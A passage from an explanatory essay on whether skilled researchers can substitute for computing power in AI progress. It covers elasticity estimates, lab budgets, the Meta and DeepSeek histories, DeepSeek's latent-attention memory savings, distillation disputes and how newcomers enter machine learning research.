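With equal weights and *ρ* = −0.4, which makes *σ* about 0.71, a lab that gets ten times the labour but no more chips would go about 2.4 times as fast. The sum in the brackets is 0.5 + 0.5 × 10<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 0.70, and raising it to the power 1/−0.4, or −2.5, gives about 2.4. With unlimited labour, the labour term shrinks to zero and the pace levels off at 0.5<sup>−2.5</sup>, a little under 6 times the original. Ten times as much of both labour and compute gives exactly 10 times the pace.

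Based on the same numbers, a lab that lost half its compute would need about 2.6 times the labour to keep its old pace. If it lost more than about 82%, no amount of labour would be enough.

The table shows the pace of progress, as a multiple of today's, when compute stays fixed and both weights are 0.5.

| *ρ* | *σ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
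| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Most of the rows are close together with ten times the labour, but they differ enormously with unlimited labour. We can therefore learn little from ordinary changes in a lab's staffing about how far skill could eventually replace computing power.

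The five lab researchers who imagined 900 times as much labour expected progress to go 2 to 20 times as fast. With equal weights, that corresponds to values of *ρ* from about −1 to −0.07, which cover nearly the whole table. Their guesses slightly overstate the effect of labour, because compute also kept growing in the scenario.

### When people limit progress as much as compute

In this equation, saying that people limit progress as much as compute means that 1% more labour would speed up progress as much as 1% more compute. With equal weights, that is true at the start, when 1% more of either adds about 0.5% to the speed of progress.

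Labour and compute stop limiting the lab equally when one grows faster than the other. After the lab in the example has ten times the labour, another 1% of labour adds only about 0.28% to output, while 1% more compute adds 0.72%. If *ρ* were 0.4 instead of −0.4, the two figures would swap, because people could more easily replace compute. So a lab can be limited equally by people and chips one year and mainly by chips the next, just because it hired more staff.

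### Borrowing an estimate from factories

Researchers at Epoch AI looked for a value of *ρ* for AI research and found no good estimate. As an example from elsewhere in the economy, they used American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between workers and machinery is estimated at about 0.7. They argued that an elasticity this low would quickly stop any acceleration from AI systems improving AI software without more chips.

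In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that factories are a poor guide to how far skill can replace computing power in AI research. Economists' estimates of *ρ*, which measures how easily one input can substitute for another, run from about −1.2 to −0.15, so the maximum pace of AI progress could be anywhere from about 2 to 100 times today's. These estimates are hard to get right even for factories.

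Most of these studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to machinery varied only about twofold, but Davidson wants to know what would happen if labour grew thousands of times. With compute fixed, doubling labour gives 1.38 times the original pace if *ρ* is −0.4 and 1.41 times if it is −0.1. No study of factories could reliably detect that difference, yet the maximum pace is about 6 times the original in the first case and 1,024 times in the second.

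Most estimates also cover short periods, and studies of longer ones tend to find values of *ρ* closer to zero. Davidson cites a possible explanation from the economist Chad Jones: a firm with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well at first, but in time it invents ways of working that suit its larger workforce. Davidson thinks that fast AI workers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since the lab would have to test its new methods, and some of those tests would need chips.

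The main objection for skill is that factory studies count workers and ignore how good they are. If a better researcher is equivalent to several ordinary ones, skill adds to *L* in the equation, and fixed compute still caps the pace. But if better judgement makes every experiment more valuable, skill multiplies *Y*, as research taste does in the AI Futures Project's model, and the pace can keep rising with skill even if compute is fixed.

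Skill can probably replace some computing power, but not all of it. Better judgement about which experiments to run can multiply the pace of research only until the lab is running the best ones available, and programming skill seems closer to extra labour.

Davidson also thinks the top speeds implied by factory estimates are implausibly low. A lab with unlimited cognitive labour could run smaller experiments, stop hopeless ones early, design better ones and improve every part of its software. A washing-machine factory has no close equivalent to running smaller experiments. Davidson finds a top speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and so puts *ρ* between −0.2 and 0.

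This is an intuition about the answer, so it isn't separate evidence for it, and insiders have had different intuitions. Three of the five lab researchers expected 900 times the labour to make progress only about three times as fast. But they were imagining more and faster copies of existing staff, while Davidson also has much more capable workers in mind.

### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

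Davidson's other main argument is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips.

A sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are near-frontier ones, which use a fixed fraction of the compute of the lab's largest training run. Better algorithms don't reduce the compute these experiments need, because the lab uses the efficiency gain to train a more capable model with the same compute.

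Davidson gives two reasons to doubt that a shortage of near-frontier experiments limits progress. First, researchers may learn to predict full-size results from smaller and smaller tests. Second, over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If those experiments limited progress, algorithms should have improved more slowly, and they did not.

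The second answer shows that the pace of progress isn't proportional to the number of near-frontier experiments. The experiments may still matter, because labs hired many more researchers over the same decade, which could have made up for having fewer experiments each. The larger runs may also have helped directly by revealing gains that small tests missed, as they did with the transformer.

### An estimate from four labs

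Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* for frontier labs instead of borrowing it. They relied on the link between *σ* and prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a lab that spends sensibly uses more compute per employee, and the size of its response shows how easily compute can replace people:

ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant

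Here *w* is average pay, *r* is the price of compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, the lab will double its compute per employee when *σ* is 1 and quadruple it when *σ* is 2.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Some of the figures were rough. The headcounts included staff who did no research, and pay came from company accounts for some years and from job adverts and salary websites for others. No lab had published its research compute, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year.

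Whitfill and Wu found that *σ* was 2.58, so people and compute were strong substitutes. When they instead measured research compute as the number of frontier-sized experiments it could support, *σ* came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the point at which extra people achieve nothing without extra experiments. Using the larger of their reported error margins, the plausible range is roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the estimate based on plain compute and zero to 0.7 for the one based on frontier experiments. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

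A hypothetical example shows how data from the same lab can support both answers. Suppose pay stays the same, the price of an arithmetic operation falls to a quarter, and the lab now uses 36 times as much research compute per employee. If compute is measured in operations, *σ* comes out at about 2.6. But suppose the lab's largest training run is also 36 times as large as before. An experiment at the scale of the largest run now costs nine times as much as one did before, because it needs 36 times the operations at a quarter of the price. The lab still runs as many of these experiments per employee despite the ninefold price rise, so *σ* comes out at zero if compute is measured in experiments of this kind.

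The choice between the estimates therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, which Davidson and the sceptics disagree about. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the version that does not adjust compute for the size of training runs. But if that version were right, making the adjustment should not have changed the estimate, yet the estimate changed drastically.

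The assumed ratio is a serious weakness of the frontier version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every lab can run the same number of frontier-sized experiments each year. These data would not show a lab cutting back on such experiments as they became more expensive. Only changes in headcount can move the estimate away from zero. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge the problem and warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

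Whether the true ratio is a half or nine to one would not matter as long as it stayed the same within each company, because the constant in the equation would absorb the difference. But the ratio can change with the kind of work, as it did between Kyutai's text model and its speech model.

More recent work has not settled the question. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, but this is between different research tasks that people or AI systems might do, and the model deliberately leaves out experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 results as inconclusive.

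### Reading the answer from a lab's budget

A simpler method needs only one year's spending data. Cunningham and colleagues prove that if a lab spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort would rise if the lab had 1% more of that input.

Suppose a lab spends $40 million on staff and $60 million on compute. Another 1% of staff costs $400,000, and another 1% of compute costs $600,000. If the lab divides its budget sensibly, the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit, so 1% more compute must help one and a half times as much as 1% more staff. If 1% more of both adds 1% to research effort, staff contribute 0.4% and compute contributes 0.6%.

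TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* reported that OpenAI's salaries were projected to be $700 million in 2024, and other reports put its research compute at $1 billion. Staff therefore made up about 41% of the combined total. On those figures, people limited OpenAI's research almost as much as compute did.

Both numbers need correcting. According to Epoch AI, the $1 billion was an accounting charge that spread the cost of research compute over several years, and it guesses that the actual cost for 2024 was about $2 billion. OpenAI reported another $3 billion as "training" compute, and nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research. If everything except the $500 million of final runs was for experiments, experimental compute was about $4.5 billion.

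The salary figure is probably too low, because OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's projected loss for the year excluded equity-based pay. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* reports that The Information, a technology news site, guessed that staff cost $1.5 billion with equity included.

The table shows how the share of spending that went to staff changes with these corrections.

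| Experimental compute in 2024 | Salaries only, $0.7 billion | With equity, $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, as first reported | 41% | 60% |
| $2 billion, corrected for accounting | 26% | 43% |
| $4.5 billion, all but final runs | 13% | 25% |

Later accounts make the highest of these figures, 41%, unlikely. TechSpot, citing leaked documents, reports that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024. If $5 billion of that was compute, $2.8 billion was left for staff, data and everything else. That is about 38% of research spending excluding the final training runs, so the share for staff alone was probably lower. The 41% figure counts only a small part of the compute OpenAI used for experiments.

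The same documents show that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, presumably for computing power. Staff therefore accounted for at most 45% of this spending, and less if OpenAI also rented chips elsewhere. The Financial Times independently confirmed the 2025 figures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*.

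Anthropic filed documents for its stock market listing in 2026, but the published reports on them don't separate research salaries. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion operating expenses in 2025, though this includes serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives a more useful figure. It estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026, up from at least $1.20 billion a year earlier.

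Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At the rate in the first half of the year, it was spending more than $2.2 million a year on this compute for each employee, including those who do no research. Even if the average employee cost $1 million a year, staff would make up only about 31% of the combined cost of staff and this compute.

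MiniMax's accounts for the first nine months of 2025 show that staff made up about 25% of its research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing a model. In most of these figures, the staff share is between an eighth and two fifths. If the labs divided their spending sensibly between staff and compute, 1% more compute would have helped between one and a half and seven times as much as 1% more staff.

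### Why budgets can mislead

If a lab can't hire all the good people it wants, as METR couldn't, the share of its budget spent on staff will understate how much additional staff would help. The same can happen with chips when they are in short supply. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in its filing that customer demand consistently exceeded its available compute, and linked its costs to capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so last year's spending partly reflects what managers expected the year before.

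Pay in equity is also hard to value. If a company grants shares before their value rises tenfold, it may end up paying its staff ten times what it intended. The relevant figure is the one managers had in mind when they made the offer, which outsiders rarely know.

Budgets also fit badly with researchers' estimates of how much compute helps. In the informal polls that Kokotajlo and Lifland reported, people expected ten times the compute to make research only 1.2 to 2 times as fast. If staff have about a third of the effect of compute, as their 25% share of the budget implies, doubling the staff would speed up research by only about 2% to 7%, which few managers would believe. Either the polls understate what compute adds at frontier labs, or the labs buy more of it than their current research justifies, perhaps because they expect to need it later.

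Cunningham and colleagues point out that even a poorly chosen budget shows how much a company believes each input is worth. Those beliefs are informative because labs know far more about their research than outsiders do, but the labs might still be wrong.

### Asking managers and running the experiment

Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey of managers that would show whether people and compute are complements or substitutes. Each manager would estimate the gain from doubling each input alone and from doubling both. The inputs are complements if the gain from doubling both is larger than the product of the two separate gains, and substitutes if it is smaller.

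Suppose a manager expects 1.3 times the progress from twice the researchers, 1.2 times from twice the compute, and 1.8 times from both. The separate gains multiply to 1.56, which is less than 1.8, so the two inputs are complements for this manager's team.

With equal weights, doubling the labour alone multiplies the pace by 1.38 if *ρ* is −0.4 and by 1.47 if *σ* is 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate. No manager can predict progress precisely enough to tell those apart. The survey could still detect strict complements, where doubling the labour alone gives no gain. Asking about ten times the labour would separate the cases better, at 2.4 and 4.6 times the pace, but managers have no experience of such a large increase.

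Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomised experiment, in which a lab could give some teams extra staff, some extra experimental compute, some both and some neither. After some months, the lab would measure how much each team had improved its models.

The experiment would also have to change teams' resources by a large factor. Suppose a typical team's progress differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6 because some problems are harder than others. If *ρ* is −0.4, a lab that doubled resources would need more than 1,700 teams in each group to detect complementarity at two standard errors. If it multiplied resources by ten, about 16 teams in each group would be enough. OpenAI has around 300 research projects, so an experiment with 64 teams is conceivable, but giving 32 of them ten times the chips would mean taking chips from almost everyone else.

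Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version of the test that replaces human labour with AI labour. A lab could give half its teams ten times the budget for AI agents, though it could not hire ten times as many engineers for them. It would have to count the chips that run the agents as a labour cost, and the test would measure only the skills that agents have. If agents write code well but choose experiments badly, a lab might gain little from ten times as many agents even if ten excellent researchers would have helped it a great deal.

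## Two company histories: Meta and DeepSeek

No lab has published a randomised experiment comparing the effects of staff and compute, so outsiders look for companies that had plenty of one and little of the other. They usually compare Meta with the Chinese company DeepSeek. In early 2025 Meta owned one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips but released a disappointing model, while DeepSeek surprised the industry with a model built using fewer and weaker chips. This is an imperfect natural experiment, because nobody assigned the chips at random and the companies differed in many other ways.

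### Meta rebuilds its AI division

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and critics widely regarded it as a failure. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise its benchmark scores. The public version did worse.

A company-wide shortage of chips is an unlikely explanation, although the Llama team may still have had fewer than it wanted. Google's disputes over allocation show how this can happen. Meta's old organisation had also succeeded before. Its Llama 3.1 was the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) when it came out in July 2024, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis review by Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026). Whatever went wrong therefore happened within a year of that release.

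Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by spending heavily on people. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang was a 28-year-old startup founder rather than a veteran researcher, as the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge* points out. Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and occasionally more than $1 billion. By the end of June it had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers from rival labs, mostly OpenAI.

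Meta's stake in Scale AI alone cost more than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that money bought a share in a working business, so the full amount overstates what Meta paid to hire Wang and the colleagues who came with him. Even so, Meta had plenty of chips and evidently thought it lacked people.

A few of the recruits left quickly. Wired reported in August 2025 that two researchers, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. Kan and colleagues reported that one of three computing infrastructure specialists whom Meta hired from OpenAI in April 2026 had quit by July because of the culture of Meta's infrastructure group. These are only a few of dozens of hires, but they suggest that high pay can attract people without making them want to stay.

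Meta also kept reorganising its AI work. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from the new division. In March 2026 it created a separate applied AI engineering unit, whose head reports to the chief technology officer rather than to Wang. Kahn reports that many people took this as Zuckerberg hedging his bets. After further layoffs in late May, about 3,000 engineers, including 70% of Meta's new graduates, were to work full-time making practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

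Fortune (2026) reports that the rebuilding unsettled employees and that some found the data work mind-numbing. Kan and colleagues think these critics underestimate the work. A useful task has to resemble a real job, be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, and have a checking method that the model can't cheat. Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, pays engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects each to produce one good task a week, or nearly $8,000 per task. If Kan and colleagues are right, Meta found a use for thousands of skilled people that didn't require them to have good research ideas.

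### How good Muse Spark was

Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), it scored 52 on a widely used index that combines many benchmarks, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18.

Much of that jump probably came from a change of technique. Muse Spark was Meta's first model to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI had introduced such models in 2024, and DeepSeek had published how to train one in January 2025. Meta could therefore learn from DeepSeek's success, so the two natural experiments aren't independent. Kan and colleagues were also less impressed by Muse Spark, which trailed two Chinese open-weight models of about the same age, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks.

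Later scores are hard to compare with earlier ones because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index. By August, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, the index listed April's Muse Spark at 43, the new Muse Spark 1.2 at 54 and the leader, Claude Opus 5, at 61. DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro scored 53 that month, according to Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta, which had far more chips, was one point ahead of DeepSeek after more than a year of rebuilding.

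Meta did better in October, when its larger Muse Wonder Full scored 56, second to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that the standard Muse Wonder scored 44 on a newer version of the index in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 later that month. Meta is again one of the leading American labs, but it has not taken the lead.

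### People, structure and compute at Meta

Meta changed its people, structure and compute between early 2025 and late 2026. To measure what each change did alone and in combination, we would need to see all eight combinations of old and new, but we have seen only two, all old and all new. Meta's data also changed when thousands of engineers began making training tasks, and the whole field improved over the same period.

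The first step of Meta's recovery seems to have come mainly from better methods, which new people or a new structure could have produced. Meta deliberately made Muse Spark small so that it could test its methods before training anything larger. It reported in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that its rebuilt pretraining could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. To get this figure, it trained a series of small models, fitted the trend, and compared the computation needed to reach a given performance.

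Epoch AI's best guess was that training methods across the field improve about tenfold every year. If so, Meta's tenfold gain in the year between the two models would mean that it had kept pace. Pretraining alone has probably improved more slowly, so Meta may have done better than average, but it was also comparing itself with a model that was widely seen as a disappointment.

More compute probably mattered more in the next step. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, its new data centre in Ohio, which Kan and colleagues expect to grow beyond three gigawatts. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares performance on the kinds of task Meta had trained for with performance on unfamiliar ones. Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than the earlier model's trend predicted, and Meta attributed this to "larger, stronger base models". That explanation combines two causes, because better data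 or design can also make a base model stronger.

These events don't isolate the effect of Meta's structure. The reorganisations may have helped the new recruits work together, or the recruits may have succeeded despite them. Showing that structure mattered would require a period in which Meta reorganised the same people with the same chips and its results changed.

### DeepSeek's staff and its chips

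DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs DeepSeek. The fund had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export rules tightened, so DeepSeek always had plenty of computing power by a university's standards. But it trained DeepSeek-V3, the model that made it famous, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with the rules.

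Liang told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that the company's researchers were mostly new graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies, and people a few years out of university. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, checked his description in 2025 by tracing the careers of about 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China.

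The study shows that a company can build a strong team almost entirely from people trained in one country, without hiring stars from foreign labs. It can't show how much of DeepSeek's success was due to those people, because DeepSeek's young staff drew attention as a result of that success, and the study did not examine similar teams at less successful Chinese companies.

DeepSeek also pays its researchers much less than Meta does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior pay at DeepSeek at roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

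Liang also described an unusually flat organisation. Researchers chose their own questions and could use the company's chips without asking for approval, and managers added people and chips once an idea looked promising. Google Brain gave its researchers similar freedom but rationed chips through a market. DeepSeek was small enough that the founder could follow most of the work, and its system might not work with several thousand people.

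Liang said the ban on shipments of advanced chips held DeepSeek back, and that money had never been the problem. Chips do seem to have been the binding constraint, although a founder who wants the ban relaxed has a reason to stress it. DeepSeek could easily afford to hire good graduates, but it could not legally buy H100s.

### How one method saved memory

DeepSeek's best-known efficiency method, multi-head latent attention, shows how skill can help make up for a shortage of hardware. It reduces the memory a model uses while writing an answer.

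For each token (a word or part of a word), attention computes a *key*, which the model uses to determine whether the token is relevant to a later one, and a *value*, the information passed on if it is. Many units called heads do this in parallel. The model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text.

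DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and each head's key and value have 128 numbers each. With ordinary attention, the cache would need 2 × 128 × 128, or 32,768, numbers per token in every layer. At two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 100,000 tokens would take up about 400 gigabytes, the combined memory of five H100s.

DeepSeek's researchers made the model compress each token's information into one short list of 512 numbers, *c*, and store only that. Each head has a learned matrix *U* that turns *c* back into a key, *k* = *Uc*. To decide how relevant the token is, the head compares the key with a *query*, *q*, from the token it is now working on:

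*q*<sup>T</sup>*k* = *q*<sup>T</sup>*Uc* = (*U*<sup>T</sup>*q*)<sup>T</sup>*c*

The right-hand side means the model can transform the query once and compare it directly with every stored *c*, without rebuilding the old keys.

That shortcut fails if the keys also carry information about word order. The standard method rotates each key by an amount that depends on the token's position. This puts a different rotation between *q* and *U* for every stored token, so no single transformation of the query works for all of them. DeepSeek's researchers solved this by giving each token a second key of only 64 numbers to carry the position, and adding the scores from the two keys.

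The cache then holds 576 numbers (512 + 64) per token in each layer, 57 times fewer than the 32,768 that ordinary attention needs. The cache for the 100,000-token text takes about 7 gigabytes and fits easily on one chip. Ordinary attention is a weak baseline, though, because many labs already let groups of heads share keys and values. Sharing at the rate Meta used in Llama 3.1's largest model would cut the 32,768 numbers to 2,048, which is about 3.6 times as many as DeepSeek's method stores. DeepSeek reported that its method kept the quality of ordinary attention in its tests, while sharing lowered it.

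The method makes answering users cheaper, and it should also help with reinforcement learning, where generating answers was the slow step for Olmo 3. It does little to reduce the arithmetic of pretraining. According to Liang, it began as one young researcher's idea, and a team then needed several months to make it work. The researchers' skill saved a lot of hardware, but only after months of experiments that also used chips.

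### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, whereas Meta had reported about 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model, on better chips. V3 was the stronger model on most of the tests DeepSeek published. This 11-fold gap is probably the best single piece of numerical evidence that skill matters, but it needs adjusting for time. V3 came out five months later, which would account for a factor of about 2.6 if methods improve tenfold a year. The remaining factor of roughly four would be explained by DeepSeek's own choices, anything it learned from American models, and whatever Meta did badly.

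The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million is the same 2.8 million hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said at the time that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, which probably cost much more. If the ratios were the same as in Kyutai's speech project, where development cost between 6.5 and 40 times as much as the final run, the full cost would be between $36 million and $220 million.

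### Whether clever methods favour labs with fewer chips

A method that saves compute helps a lab catch up only if its rivals can't use it too. Suppose one lab has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and the smaller lab finds a way to get twice as much out of each unit. If it keeps the method secret, the gap falls from tenfold to fivefold, but if it publishes the method, as DeepSeek did, the larger lab can adopt it and the gap returns to tenfold.

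Epoch AI applied this test to three ways a lab with little compute might keep up. The first is to invent better methods faster. A shortage pushes researchers to look for ways to use less compute, and a lab with smaller training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But testing ideas takes compute, and some methods, like the transformer, give larger gains at larger scale. Rich labs can also outbid poor ones for researchers. Epoch AI concludes that invention, if anything, favours rich labs.

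The second way is to copy methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can copy too, and they keep advancing while a lab that copied them trains its model. Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments either, as the budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai show.

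The third, usually called distillation, is to train on a rival model's answers. This does favour the lab that is behind, because the leader has no better model to learn from. The essay guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier.

The argument is persuasive about tenfold gaps that last. It is less persuasive about skill, because it depends on rich labs having people at least as good and using them well. In 2025 Meta had the compute and could afford the salaries, but it still fell behind a lab with far less compute and money.

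### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs with less compute than their American rivals, so how far they trail the best closed models is a rough measure of what efficiency can achieve. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap in days by finding, for each major open-weight release, when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time.

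| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek-R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025, was further behind than Meta's Llama 3.1 had been six months earlier. Amazon trails Moonshot by about three months despite having far more chips. It also rents chips to customers, so it may have given Ergo only a small share.

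If better methods make each chip ten times as productive every year, a 93-day lag is roughly equivalent to having 1.8 times less compute. Epoch AI's range of two to fifty times a year gives 1.2 to 2.7. These figures would be larger if the leaders' training runs were also growing. They are still well below the tenfold difference in compute that Epoch AI describes between some Chinese labs and the frontier, so efficiency, copying and distillation together seem to have compensated for much of that difference.

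Benchmarks may make the followers look better than they are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against judging every model on one fixed set of tests, because each test belongs to a particular period. They also say nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas they think 2026 models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks as Anthropic's. On the harder index that Artificial Analysis now uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

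### Copying as another explanation

If DeepSeek trained its models on the output of American ones, some of its apparent skill came from American companies' compute. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused it of doing so in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract reasoning and other abilities for training R1 and V3, and that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also disputed the $5.6 million figure because it left out the true cost of data obtained this way.

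CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that China rejected the accusation. Its embassy in Washington called it a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited Chinese progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek had already told the reviewers of its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included some AI-written text.

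Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and outsiders can't inspect DeepSeek's training data. But distillation could plausibly have made a difference. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to pass on much of its ability. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition test, close to R1's 79.8%, though one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%.

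Distillation can't account for everything DeepSeek did. DeepSeek can't have obtained latent attention from a rival's answers, because they don't show how the rival's model stores keys and values. Distillation also doesn't provide the software that kept 2,048 chips working together. The accusation mainly weakens comparisons of benchmark scores, including the 11-fold gap with Llama 3.1, and has little effect on the evidence from DeepSeek's published methods.

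Chips and American models became harder for Chinese labs to access in late 2026. The American government tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases for lack of advanced chips, and suggests that the Chinese labs' lag could grow to nine months. DeepSeek is moving some of its work to Huawei's chips. If the lag grows while the same researchers stay, their results will have depended more on chips and American models than the scores of 2025 and 2026 suggested.

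## Routes into machine learning research

DeepSeek built its team largely from new graduates, while Meta hired many of its best-known researchers from rival labs. The field as a whole grows only when somebody trains a newcomer or recruits one from another subject. Most newcomers arrive through a doctorate, a paid residency or fellowship, an engineering job, or independent work they made public.

### The doctorate

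A doctorate usually takes four to six years in the United States. The student works under a professor, learns to choose a research question, runs experiments and writes papers for other researchers to review. Universities choose students by their grades, their earlier research and recommendation letters from past supervisors.

Few people enter the field through an AI doctorate each year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical review, reports that 442 people with new AI doctorates took jobs in the United States and Canada in 2024, up from 362 in 2022. Of these, 288 joined companies, 145 joined universities and nine went into government. A wider pool of about 4,000 people a year earn American doctorates in computer science or electrical engineering, and some of them move into AI later.

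Employers judge these graduates partly by their papers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) traced the careers of 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Each AI paper published before graduation was associated with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of working at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM, a 7% increase on the average chance.

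Better researchers publish more papers, so this doesn't show that the papers themselves helped. To find out, Miserocchi and colleagues used ICLR, a leading conference that makes its rejected submissions and reviewers' scores public. Among 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. Students and postdocs gained most.

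The comparison is convincing because, of two papers with nearly the same scores, one can be accepted and the other rejected. It also suggests that employers rely heavily on a noisy signal, since some accepted papers did badly in the 2026 audits. The six companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, which may hire differently.

### Company residencies

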